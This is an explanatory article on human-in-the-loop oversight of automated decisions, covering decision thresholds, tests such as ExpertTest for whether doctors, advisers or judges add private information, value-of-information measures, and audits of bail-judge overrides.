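# Human-in-the-loop oversight: what information people supply to automated decisions

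## What a person can add to an automated decision

A human-in-the-loop system requires a person to decide, approve or answer before its output takes effect. For example, a doctor signs off a computer's suggestion to send a patient home, a judge reads a risk score before ruling on bail, or a programmer clicks "allow" before an AI agent deletes a folder. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to several fields. In aviation the person guards against unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons they authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning their responses can become training data. The user of an AI agent may do all three at once, usually while trying to get other work done.

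A common argument for keeping a person in the loop is that they supply something the system lacks. This may be a fact about the case, a view on how bad one mistake is compared with another, or knowledge that the rules forbid a certain step. Anyone who wants to preserve this contribution, or check whether it exists, has to know which kind to look for. For example, a better sensor might replace a person who supplies facts, but not one who decides how much a mistake matters.

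### In, on and out of the loop

The arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If she is in the loop, the process waits. If she is on the loop, meaning that she monitors the system and can intervene, it goes ahead. If she is out of the loop, it goes ahead and nobody can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An influential scale of automation puts the two on adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the scale hides a difference in kind, and they seem right, because a distracted supervisor delays the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

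One person can hold several of these positions. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (in the loop), picks its own route unless she objects (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react (out of the loop). But if she can adjust the emergency braking's sensitivity beforehand, she can influence that decision too. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" and count it as a way of being on the loop.

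That leaves people four options: they can approve or refuse an output, override it by choosing something other than what the system recommended, answer a question from the system, or set a rule beforehand.

These acts convey very different amounts of information. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the oracle machine from computability theory, a computer that can pause, consult an outside source and continue with the answer. With a person as the outside source, a query is "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, not counting an emergency stop. A route planner that shows the driver a single route to accept or ignore makes no real query. If it offers several routes, labelled fastest or most fuel-efficient, and she picks one, it has made a real query. If she types that she wants to visit her sibling and the planner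 asks when, with whom and carrying what, her answers might lead it to suggest the train or another day.

Chiodo and colleagues treat the accept-or-ignore version as monitoring, and so as on the loop. By Baum and Laux's test, a compulsory sign-off is in the loop however routine it is. Baum and Laux's test is more useful for naming the arrangements because it shows whether the output can take effect without the person. The oracle test captures a different distinction. A doctor who can only approve or refuse a discharge may know that the patient takes blood thinners. Her refusal will keep him in hospital, but it won't correct the risk estimate, and the log won't show why she refused.

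### The decision as a formula

At its simplest, an automated decision picks, from the permitted actions, the one with the highest expected value:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \sum_{o} P(o\mid a,x)\,w(o)$$

In this formula, $a$ is an action, $A$ is the set of permitted actions, and the sum runs over every outcome $o$ on the designer's list. The symbol $x$ is the information about the case that has reached the system, and $P(o\mid a,x)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the system takes action $a$, given that information. The weight $w(o)$ is a number for how good or bad the outcome is taken to be. "Arg max" selects the action $a^{*}$ that makes the sum largest. In medicine the weights are often in quality-adjusted life years, the example that *Rational decision making in medicine* uses to explain the rule. Many systems never compute the sum explicitly, but a risk score with a cut-off still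 implies one, because any cut-off is the right one for some ratio of the harm of a false positive to the harm of a false negative.

A person can change three things in this formula.

Case facts are information about the situation at hand that changes the probability of each outcome. They enter through $x$. *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), separates the recorded data that an algorithm receives, such as age, charges and criminal history, from what only the judge sees, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. Facts that the person can observe and the system cannot are the person's private information.

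Outcome weights, the $w(o)$, represent how good or bad each outcome is considered to be, including priorities among aims and tolerance of risk. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) distinguishes prediction, which uses the information you have to produce information you don't, from judgment, which works out what the possible results are worth. It argues that human judgment is needed when nobody can write the objective as code in advance. It also called judgment "uniquely human" for the time being, but a language model will now readily propose a set of weights. The better reason for asking a person now is that a hospital, a patient or a legislature has the standing to decide how many needless admissions are worth accepting to avoid one missed bleed, and a system does not acquire that standing by predicting well.

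Limits change $A$ by ruling out some actions, or by allowing them only with permission, whatever the expected benefit. For example, a kidney transplant candidate in the United States must give written informed consent before receiving offers of the kidneys with the poorest expected function, those above 85% on a standard index (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*). A limit differs from a large penalty because enough expected benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, but it cannot remove the need for consent.

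The weights and limits together determine the objective, which is what the system's choices actually maximise. Case facts don't change the objective, only how well the system achieves it. A doctor may also add a new action to the list $A$, such as six hours of observation and a second blood test. This fits the scheme less neatly, but it is mostly a case fact too, because she adds knowledge of what the new action would probably lead to.

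### A patient with a stomach bleed

Emergency departments have to decide whether to admit or discharge people with bleeding in the stomach or gut. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 such patients at three hospitals. A standard aid for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

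Suppose a system turns data of this kind into a probability $p$ that the bleed is serious. Let a correct decision cost nothing, a needless admission cost 1 and a missed serious bleed cost 20. (The numbers are illustrative.) Costs are weights with the sign reversed, so the highest expected value is the lowest expected cost. Admitting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\times 1$, because the cost arises only if the bleed was not serious. Discharging has an expected cost of $p\times 20$. Admitting is cheaper when

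$$1-p<20p,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{21}\approx 4.8\%.$$

In general the decision threshold, the estimated probability above which the system acts, is

$$t=\frac{c_{\text{needless}}}{c_{\text{needless}}+c_{\text{missed}}}.$$

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's medical version of this threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With $B=20$ and $H=1$, the threshold is again 1/21. It depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $H$, so doubling both changes nothing. That ratio varies widely in ordinary practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy.

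When beds are short, a needless admission keeps out someone who needs the bed. If that raises the harm of a needless admission to 4, the threshold for admission rises to 4/24, or about 16.7%. The system then sends home a patient at 10% risk whom it would have admitted the day before, although nothing about him has changed.

Before he leaves, he mentions that he takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include them, and Alur and colleagues note that the patient's electronic record may not list them either. Suppose patients with a serious bleed are three times as likely to report taking blood thinners as patients without one. His odds of a serious bleed rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, which is above even the higher threshold. Then he refuses to stay. Admission is no longer in $A$, and the system must choose among the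 remaining options, perhaps discharge with an appointment the next morning.

| Situation | Risk | Threshold | Expected cost of admitting | Expected cost of discharging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10% | 4.8% | 0.9 | 2.0 | Admit |
| Beds short (a weight changes) | 10% | 16.7% | 3.6 | 2.0 | Discharge |
| Beds short, patient mentions blood thinners (a case fact) | 25% | 16.7% | 3.0 | 5.0 | Admit |
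| Beds short, same patient refuses admission (a limit) | 25% | none applies | not available | 5.0 | Discharge with follow-up |

On the ordinary day, the blood thinners would have made no difference, since 10% was already enough to admit him. A person's information is useful to the decision only when it changes the choice, which depends on the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues reach a related result with a simple model of a choice between a safe action and a risky one. Without a prediction, their decision-maker plays safe and changes her mind only if she discovers a hidden advantage to the risky action. With a good prediction, she takes the risk more often, and discovering a hidden drawback can then change her mind. If the model carries over, people will need to spot reasons to hold back more often as systems improve.

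A refusal is also different from a strong dislike of hospitals. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a factor that reflects the patient's own values. If a man considers a needless admission three times as bad as the hospital does, his threshold for admission on an ordinary day is 3/23, or 13%. At 10% risk he would rather go home, just like a man who refuses outright. But if a blood test then puts the risk at 20%, his own values favour staying, whereas the man who refused still goes home unless he changes his mind.

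Asking a system simply to be accurate is also a choice of weights, because it counts both mistakes equally and sets the threshold at 50%. Of the cut-offs that Alur and colleagues compared, the most accurate was to admit patients who scored above 7. It was right for 79% of patients, against 60% for admitting everyone above 1. But it discharged 27% of those who went on to need urgent treatment, die or come back within 30 days, while the lower cut-off discharged 2%. About 42 in every 100 patients had one of those outcomes. If a needless admission has a weight of 1 and a wrong discharge a weight of 20, the weighted mistakes add up to roughly 236 per 100 patients with the higher cut-off and roughly 56 with the lower one.

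Pollack and colleagues' kidney system uses the same kind of number, called β. The system estimates the probability that some patient will accept a donated kidney within the first 100 offers. If acceptance seems unlikely, the system recommends placing the kidney out of sequence, bypassing people with higher priority, because the organ may spoil while offers go down the list. Bypassing them needlessly carries a penalty of β, and leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue carries a penalty of 1, so the system recommends out-of-sequence placement when the probability is below $1/(1+\beta)$. Pollack and colleagues mainly use β = 0.5, which sets the threshold at two thirds, so a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance goes out of sequence. At β = 1 the threshold is one half and the same kidney stays in the queue. They trained their models on 100,674 organs to estimate the probability, but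 they could not have worked out what β ought to be from any number of such records.

Doctors may raise their threshold for admitting patients when beds are short, but the evidence is mixed. *The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department* (Blom, Jonsson and colleagues, 2014) examined 118,668 visits to one Swedish hospital. Doctors there admitted 31.5% of patients when fewer than 95% of beds were occupied and 28.7% when occupancy was above 105%. After adjustment for age, complaint, urgency and several other factors, the odds of admission at the fullest times were 0.74 of those at the emptiest. This is consistent with a rising threshold, although the records do not show what the doctors were weighing. *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department* (Tolestam Heyman, Engström and colleagues, 2020) found no such pattern in 89,503 visits to two other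 Swedish hospitals. Average occupancy there was 87%, against about 95% in the earlier study, so beds may seldom have been short enough to matter. Where doctors do adjust, a system with a fixed 4.8% threshold would admit some patients on full days whom the doctors would send home.

A full ward is a fact that a hospital could feed into the system as a bed count, but the count would not measure how bad it is to turn the next patient away. The border between facts and weights depends partly on which outcomes the designer has listed. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) uses a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke, from wearable sensor data. In the paper's simplified analysis, the threshold for sending someone for further tests falls from 38% to 29% to 22% as the yearly risk of stroke after a missed diagnosis rises from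 2.5% to 3.7% to 5.5%. Stroke risk is a fact about the patient, but here it is part of the weight given to an error because the listed outcome is "missed diagnosis". If the listed outcome were "stroke", the same number would be a probability. Anyone classifying what a person contributes should therefore fix the list of outcomes first.

The example makes a similar simplification by counting the loss of the scarce bed only when the admission turns out to be needless. Adding the extra 3 units to every admission would put the threshold at 4/21, or 19%.

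### What else the person brings

Institutions also keep people in the loop for reasons that don't require the person to know anything the system lacks. Someone should be accountable for the decision. A defendant or a patient may be owed a hearing from another human, even one who will reach the same conclusion as the machine. The law gives the person other roles. A test showing that the person adds no information is therefore not evidence against these reasons.

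A person added to an automated decision can absorb the blame while a faulty system stays in place. Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for such a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. Baum and Laux add that a person in the loop who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is not overseeing anything.

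People add errors as well as information. One source of error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. To the extent that the radiologists followed the suggestions, their answers only repeated the system's output.

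Other errors have nothing to do with the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model of the judge includes the facts that only she can see, and also a noise term for things like fatigue and a defendant's demeanour. Alur and colleagues cite a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges handed down longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly, a factor that is unrelated to the defendant and that no judge would defend using.

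## Testing whether the person knows something the data lack

Comparing a person's accuracy with the system's is a simple way to check whether she adds case facts, though the result depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. In the stomach-bleed data, emergency doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 1 was right for 60%. But the doctors discharged only about 1% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, and the cut-off that missed equally few, admitting everyone with a score above 0, was right for only 53%.

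There is a deeper problem with comparing accuracy, which is that a person can predict badly and still know something that no algorithm could extract from the data. Alur and colleagues show this with an invented example. The outcome is $Y=X+U+\epsilon_1$, where $X$ is in the data, $U$ is something only the expert can see, and $\epsilon_1$ is luck. $X$ varies evenly between −2 and 2, $U$ varies evenly between −1 and 1, and the luck has a variance of 1. The algorithm has only $X$, so its best forecast is $X$ itself. The expert sees both but uses them crudely. She notices only whether each one is positive or negative, and she adds some random error of her own:

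$$\hat Y=\operatorname{sign}(X)+\operatorname{sign}(U)+\epsilon_2$$

Her mean squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, and rescaling her forecasts lowers it to 1.92 at best. Anyone judging by accuracy would drop her and lose the sign of $U$, which her forecasts contain and no amount of data on $X$ would reveal. If the algorithm subtracted $\operatorname{sign}(X)$ from her forecast and added a quarter of the remainder to its own, its error would fall to about 1.21.

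An expert who noticed only the sign of $X$ would also do worse in the same comparison, and her forecasts would add no information beyond $X$. An auditor has to distinguish these two people without any record of $U$.

### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur and colleagues' test for this, ExpertTest, starts from the null hypothesis that the person has nothing to add:

$$H_0:\quad Y\perp\hat Y\mid X$$

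If the person has no useful information beyond the recorded data $X$, their prediction $\hat Y$ is statistically independent of the outcome $Y$ among cases with the same $X$. Suppose two patients have identical records, a doctor admits one and discharges the other, and only one turns out to have needed to be admitted. If the doctor has no useful private information, she is as likely to have admitted the wrong patient as the right one.

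The auditor needs the recorded data, the person's decision and the outcome for a set of past cases. The procedure is then:

1. Pair the cases whose recorded data are closest, using each case once, until there are $L$ pairs.
2. Count the person's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions and leave the data and outcomes where they were. Count the mistakes again.
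4. Repeat step 3 many times. Alur and colleagues did so 1,000 times.
5. Find $\tau$, the share of these shuffled datasets with fewer mistakes than the real one, breaking ties at random.

If the pairs match exactly, $\tau$ is in effect the p-value, the probability that someone with no private information would do this well by luck. A small value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

Here is a toy version with six pairs of patients, each pair identical on paper.

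| Pair | What the doctor did | Mistakes | Mistakes after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Admitted the patient who needed care, discharged the one who did not | 0 each | 2 each |
| 5 | Admitted the patient who did not need care, discharged the one who did | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | Admitted both, though only one needed care | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made three mistakes. Swapping pair 6 changes nothing, so only the other five pairs matter, and there are 32 equally likely ways to swap or not swap them. One of these, swapping pair 5 alone, gives fewer than three mistakes. Five give exactly three: no swaps, or pair 5 together with one of the first four. The other 26 give more. Counting each tie as half, $\tau$ is 3.5/32, or about 0.11. A doctor with no private information would do this well about one time in nine, so the evidence is weak. If she had also got pair 5 right, $\tau$ would have been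 0.5/32, or about 0.016.

Each swap that changes the number of errors either adds or removes one needless admission and one wrong discharge together. The test result is therefore the same whether a wrong discharge is considered as bad as a needless admission or twenty times worse. A doctor also gains nothing by being more cautious than her colleagues, because the result depends only on which of two matching patients she admitted.

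### What the emergency doctors could see

The patients in the stomach-bleed study came to the emergency departments of one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. Alur and colleagues matched them on the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. They counted patients as needing admission if the patients died or returned with bleeding within 30 days, or had an urgent procedure. The researchers could see only returns to the same health system, so they will have missed some.

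Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference, which isn't surprising when doctors admit 86% of patients. In the other 44, the doctors had admitted the right patient 42 times and the wrong one twice (p < 0.001). With only the closest 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value 0.061, so a smaller study could easily have missed the effect. The result held when patients were matched on the total score alone (36 to 3). It also held with exact laboratory values instead of the score's broad bands (36 to 6), although no two patients then matched perfectly.

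This is strong evidence that the doctors used information outside the nine inputs, which no algorithm trained on those inputs alone could replace. But that information might still have been available to a computer. Age, for example, is not one of the nine inputs, but every hospital records it. A doctor who kept the older of two matching patients might pass the test by using age, which a better algorithm could also use.

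If the question is whether the person knows something that the available data lack, a missing variable of this kind produces a false positive. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who uses $U$. Their test rejected the null hypothesis in 94% of datasets when they matched cases on $X$ alone, but in only 3% when they also matched on $U$. An auditor should therefore match on everything that a realistic replacement system would have, not just on the current system's inputs.

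Poor matching causes false positives for a similar reason. If one patient in a pair has lower blood pressure and the doctor keeps him in the hospital, she may be right for a reason that is already in the data. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert with no private information, using 500 cases and three recorded variables. When they forced every case into a pair, however bad the match, the test gave a false positive every time. Using fewer, closer pairs reduces this risk. In the hospital data, the first 1,000 pairs all matched exactly, but pairing nearly everyone would have added 265 pairs that did not.

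A test with too few pairs can easily miss real knowledge. In another simulation with 200 cases and 25 pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting the expert's knowledge only if she chose correctly in about 75% of pairs. With 1,200 cases and 150 pairs, about 60% was enough. A small audit that finds nothing is therefore weak grounds for removing the person from the process. Close matches are also harder to find when there are many variables. Alur and colleagues suggest that an auditor could then train one model with the person's decision and one without it, and compare their predictions on new cases.

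### When the person's action changes the outcome

ExpertTest treats a decision as a forecast that does not affect the outcome. This was only roughly true of the stomach bleed cases, because a patient has to be in hospital to have an urgent procedure there. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem. In many other jobs, the purpose of a decision is to change the outcome.

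*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to college advising at Georgia State University, where an early-warning system flagged at-risk students and advisers decided what to do. In a randomised trial that began in 2016, 520 students received intensive advising of this kind and 517 received ordinary advising. After four years, the first group's grade average was 0.16 points higher. None of the other ten institutions in the trial saw significant benefits, which is a good reason to ask what Georgia State's advisers contributed. The researchers had logs of 5,269 meetings, in which five advisers recorded which of 20 interventions they used.

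They call an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of a fact missing from the algorithm's data, and that fact makes the action more helpful than it would otherwise be. For example, one student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser put together a timetable with classrooms close together. The same timetable would do little for most other students.

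Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of students, actions and outcomes, however many there are, cannot establish expert targeting, in which an adviser picks out the students who would benefit from an action. Suppose that students whose adviser recommends tutoring do better than matching students who were not recommended it. Tutoring may help everyone, and the adviser may have recommended it at random. Or tutoring may be useless, and she may have recommended it to students who seemed keen. Or she may have spotted the students who would benefit. The data can look the same in all three cases. A swap test can only show that action and outcome are related among matching students. Expert targeting implies such a relation, unless two effects happen to cancel exactly, but the relation can also exist without expert targeting.

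The direction of the relation is no guide either. Advisers who help the students in most trouble will make their help look harmful, so Schechtman and colleagues tested for links with both good and bad outcomes. After excluding students with missing data, they had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five interventions passed:

| Intervention | Students who received it were | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
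| Developing a degree plan | more likely to have high grades that term | 0.040 |
| Asking the student to make an appointment | less likely to have high grades that term | 0.040 |
| Correcting the timetable | less likely to have high grades that term | 0.050 |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | less likely to have high grades that term | 0.050 |
| Recommending a timetable | more likely to return the next term | 0.040 |

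These p-values are just below 0.05, so the evidence is much weaker than in the hospital study. First-year interventions showed no significant link with staying enrolled or graduating after four years. The five types of intervention account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions that the advisers logged, and Schechtman and colleagues conclude that two thirds of all interventions were plausibly targeted with expertise. That seems generous, because it counts every intervention of a given type once the type as a whole passes the test.

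The objection about missing variables also applies to the matching. Schechtman and colleagues matched students on their current semester and on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as school grades and entrance-test scores. An adviser who reacted to a course the student failed last term would appear to have private information, even though the university had the grade on file.

The advisers' written notes show more clearly which facts they used. One adviser let a student drop a maths course after hearing that the student was struggling and wanted to retake it in the summer. Another learned that a student had no permanent home. Of the 166 reasons that advisers gave for asking a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, most often a missed appointment or a failure to book one. Missed appointments would be easy to record in a database, unlike a student's housing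 troubles.

The notes also showed another possible explanation for one of the results. Students often asked for timetable advice themselves, and a student who asks about next term's classes is probably already planning to return. The swap test can't show any of this, so an organisation that wants to know which facts its staff contribute should have them write down their reasons, at least for a sample of cases.

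### Measuring how much the information is worth

A p-value measures the strength of the evidence that a person has private information, not how much that information helps. The usual measure of its usefulness is the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

The patient at 10% risk was sent home when beds were short, at an expected cost of 2.0. A doctor could first ask whether he takes blood thinners. If 30% of patients with serious bleeds and 10% of the others would say yes, then 12% of patients like him would say yes overall. Their risk is 25%, and the doctor would admit them at an expected cost of 3.0. The other 88% have a risk of about 8%, and she would discharge them at an expected cost of about 1.6. Asking the question therefore lowers the average expected cost to 1.76, a reduction of 0.24 per patient. Knowing for certain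 which bleeds were serious would reduce it by the full 2.0, so the question achieves 12% of the possible reduction.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, turn this into a general method. Let $R(V)$ be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the information $V$, knows how it relates to the outcome, and always picks the best action. The value of $V$ is $R(V)-R(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no information about the case. What a person adds to an AI system is

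$$R(\text{AI}\cup\text{person})-R(\text{AI}).$$

To estimate what the person adds, the auditor trains one model to predict the outcome from the AI's output alone, and another to predict it from the AI's output and the person's judgment together. The auditor then uses each model's probabilities to choose the best action in every case, and the difference between the two average payoffs is the person's contribution. Both models need to be well calibrated, so that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The method measures what an ideal reader could learn from the person's judgments, so the person doesn't have to be rational, and someone who was reliably wrong would score as well as someone who was reliably right.

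Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment that Groh and colleagues published in 2022 on deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated by AI. The 5,524 participants, who had no special training, watched videos and gave their confidence, as a percentage, that each was fake. They then saw an AI detector's estimate and could revise their answer. Guo and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. They set 0% at the best score anyone could get without looking at the video, and 100% at the best score from all the recorded signals: the AI's predictions, both rounds of human answers, and seven features that researchers had labelled by hand, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

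On this scale, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the attainable information, people's first answers about 15%, and their revised answers about 30%. These percentages measure information, not accuracy, although the detector's accuracy also happened to be about 65%. A score of 100% would cover only what the researchers recorded, so a perfect observer could learn more from the videos.

The 15% measures how much people's answers contributed on their own. Added to the AI's predictions, they could contribute anything from nothing to the 35% that those predictions leave over, depending on how much the two overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that more overlap means less gain from a second source, even for a perfectly rational decision-maker. A signal can also be useless alone but valuable in combination with another. If a prize depends on whether two coins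 match, seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the result until you see the other.

The drop from 65% to 30% is the most worrying result for anyone designing oversight. Participants could have passed on all of the detector's information by copying its estimate, but the answers they gave after seeing it carried less than half as much. A system that kept only their final answers would have lost information by including people.

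Professionals can do better at supplying information that a model lacks. Guo and colleagues also compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays with five AI models, using blood tests for heart problems as the ground truth. The reports added information to every model, and each model added at least 20% of the total available information to the reports.

Often nobody has recorded what the person saw. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) suggests using the person's decisions as a stand-in for that information. If adding the decisions to the model's recorded inputs raises the best attainable score, the person has probably used information outside those inputs. This method resembles ExpertTest, but its result is in units of payoff. It is just as vulnerable to a variable the auditor forgot to include.

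### Information that cannot change the decision

On an ordinary day, asking the same question can't change the decision, because even a patient who says no has a risk of about 8%, above the 4.8% threshold for admission. His answer is still as informative about the bleed as it was when beds were short.

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) criticise audits like ExpertTest on these grounds and propose measuring "boundary regret", the loss from sticking with the system's choice after hearing from the person. When beds are short and the patient says yes, the system's choice to discharge him has a loss of 5.0 and admitting him has a loss of 3.0, so the regret is 2.0. This happens with 12% of patients, so the average regret is 0.24, which matches the value of the question calculated above. Shah and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that average boundary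 regret always equals the value of consulting the person. If nothing the person might say would move the probability across the threshold, consulting her has no value for that decision, however much she improves the forecast.

Shah and colleagues tested how much a person's additional information matters, using an AI classifier and five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. This gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. On average, the radiologists' readings improved the forecasts substantially. The researchers then varied the payoffs to produce three thresholds for acting as though the condition were present. For each threshold, they looked at the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most.

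| Threshold | Combinations where the reader could change any decision | Strongest disagreements with no decision value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| 1/6 | 25 of 25 | 28.3% |
| 5/6 | 7 of 25 | 97.4% |

The readers, the images and the classifier were the same throughout. At the highest threshold, almost all of the strongest disagreements were irrelevant to the decision. The "truth" for each reader was the majority vote of the other four, so some of what looks like knowledge of the patient may be habits that radiologists share. That would make the readers seem to know more than they do, but it doesn't affect the point about thresholds.

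An auditor therefore needs the outcome weights before she can tell whether a person's information is worth obtaining. If people disagree about the weights, she can repeat the calculation at many thresholds. In the chest X-ray analysis by Guo and colleagues, one of the five AI models carried the most information at every threshold they tried, so a hospital could have chosen it without agreeing on the weights.

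None of these methods can detect a person who contributes weights or limits, because they measure only how well her decisions track an outcome that the auditor has chosen. Suppose a doctor wants to admit two patients with identical records, but one refuses. The patient who refused goes home and comes back bleeding a week later, while the other recovers without treatment. The doctor respected a limit, but ExpertTest counts this pair against her, as if she had chosen to admit the wrong patient. Likewise, a judge who overrides a risk score out of concern for a defendant's children may seem to have no useful information, when she is pursuing a different aim.

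## Telling overrides based on facts from overrides based on different aims

A judge who overrides a risk score may know something the score leaves out, weigh the outcomes differently, or be mistaken. The log entry is the same in all three cases, a recommendation to detain followed by a release, but the remedies differ. A missing fact might belong among the system's inputs, a disagreement about weights needs a decision from someone with the authority to set them, and repeated mistakes are a reason to give the judge less discretion.

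An organisation can separate these explanations in four steps:

1. Have the person record each override, and her reason for it, before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Find comparable cases that other people decided, preferably ones that reached them by chance.
3. Compare the outcomes, after allowing for how cautious each person is.
4. Ask which legitimate aims the measured outcome leaves out, and whether they could explain the remaining differences.

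Recorded reasons are not enough on their own, because people can be wrong about why they made a decision. Judges setting bail say they weigh charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but a 1975 study cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that they seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Agreement with a system can also mislead, because a recommendation alone may sway a judge. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

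### Different thresholds and different rankings

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies overrides by bail judges, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. The study covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, those with the highest score for new crime. Judges overrode it in 54% of these cases, and in 12% of the cases where it recommended release.

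Some of these overrides could simply reflect a different tolerance for risk. Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 16 of 100 defendants, but a judge thinks jail is harmful enough that only ten should be detained. If she releases the six with the lowest risk scores among the 16, she overrides the algorithm six times by raising the threshold for detention, while still accepting its ranking of the defendants by risk.

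Now suppose she detains only six of the ten highest scorers and fills the other four places with people the algorithm would have released. She still detains ten people, but the log shows 14 overrides. Six of them again reflect her threshold. The other eight come from four swaps, each time releasing someone with a high score and detaining someone with a lower one. Only the swaps show whether she is better than the algorithm at judging who is dangerous.

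Angelova and colleagues isolate the swaps by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

$M_j$ is the share of judge $j$'s released defendants who commit misconduct. $M_{s(j)}$ is what that share would be if the algorithm released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. The difference $M_j - M_{s(j)}$ is zero for a judge who only moved the threshold. If it is negative, her departures from the algorithm's ranking reduced misconduct, either because she had private information or because she used the recorded data better than a fairly crude score did. If it is positive, her departures increased misconduct.

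### Outcomes that nobody sees

Court records show how defendants behaved after a judge released them, but not how those she detained would have behaved, including some the algorithm would have released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the data contain outcomes only for cases that received a particular decision. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that lenders face it too, because a loan has an outcome only if the applicant accepts the terms.

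Detained defendants may be riskier than released ones with the same score if the judge has private information. Suppose 100 defendants have identical scores, but 30 show a warning sign that only the judge can see. If released, 40% of those 30 would commit misconduct, compared with 10% of the other 70. The judge detains the 30 and releases the rest, 10% of whom commit misconduct. An auditor who assumes the same rate for the detained group will conclude that she had no good reason to detain them. He will also expect a misconduct rate of 10% if the algorithm released all 100, when the true rate would be 19%.

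*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, an auditor can only find a range for the answer. That range may be too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

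Assigning cases to judges nearly at random narrows the range. The court in the study runs around the clock with judges on a rota, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but their release rates range from just above 70% to over 95%. Lenient judges release some people whom a strict judge would have detained, which shows what happens when those people go free.

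If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be the average for the whole pool. No judge did, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to 100%, where it reached 14.7%. They repeated this for the defendants with risk scores below each possible cut-off. Each result estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released only that group.

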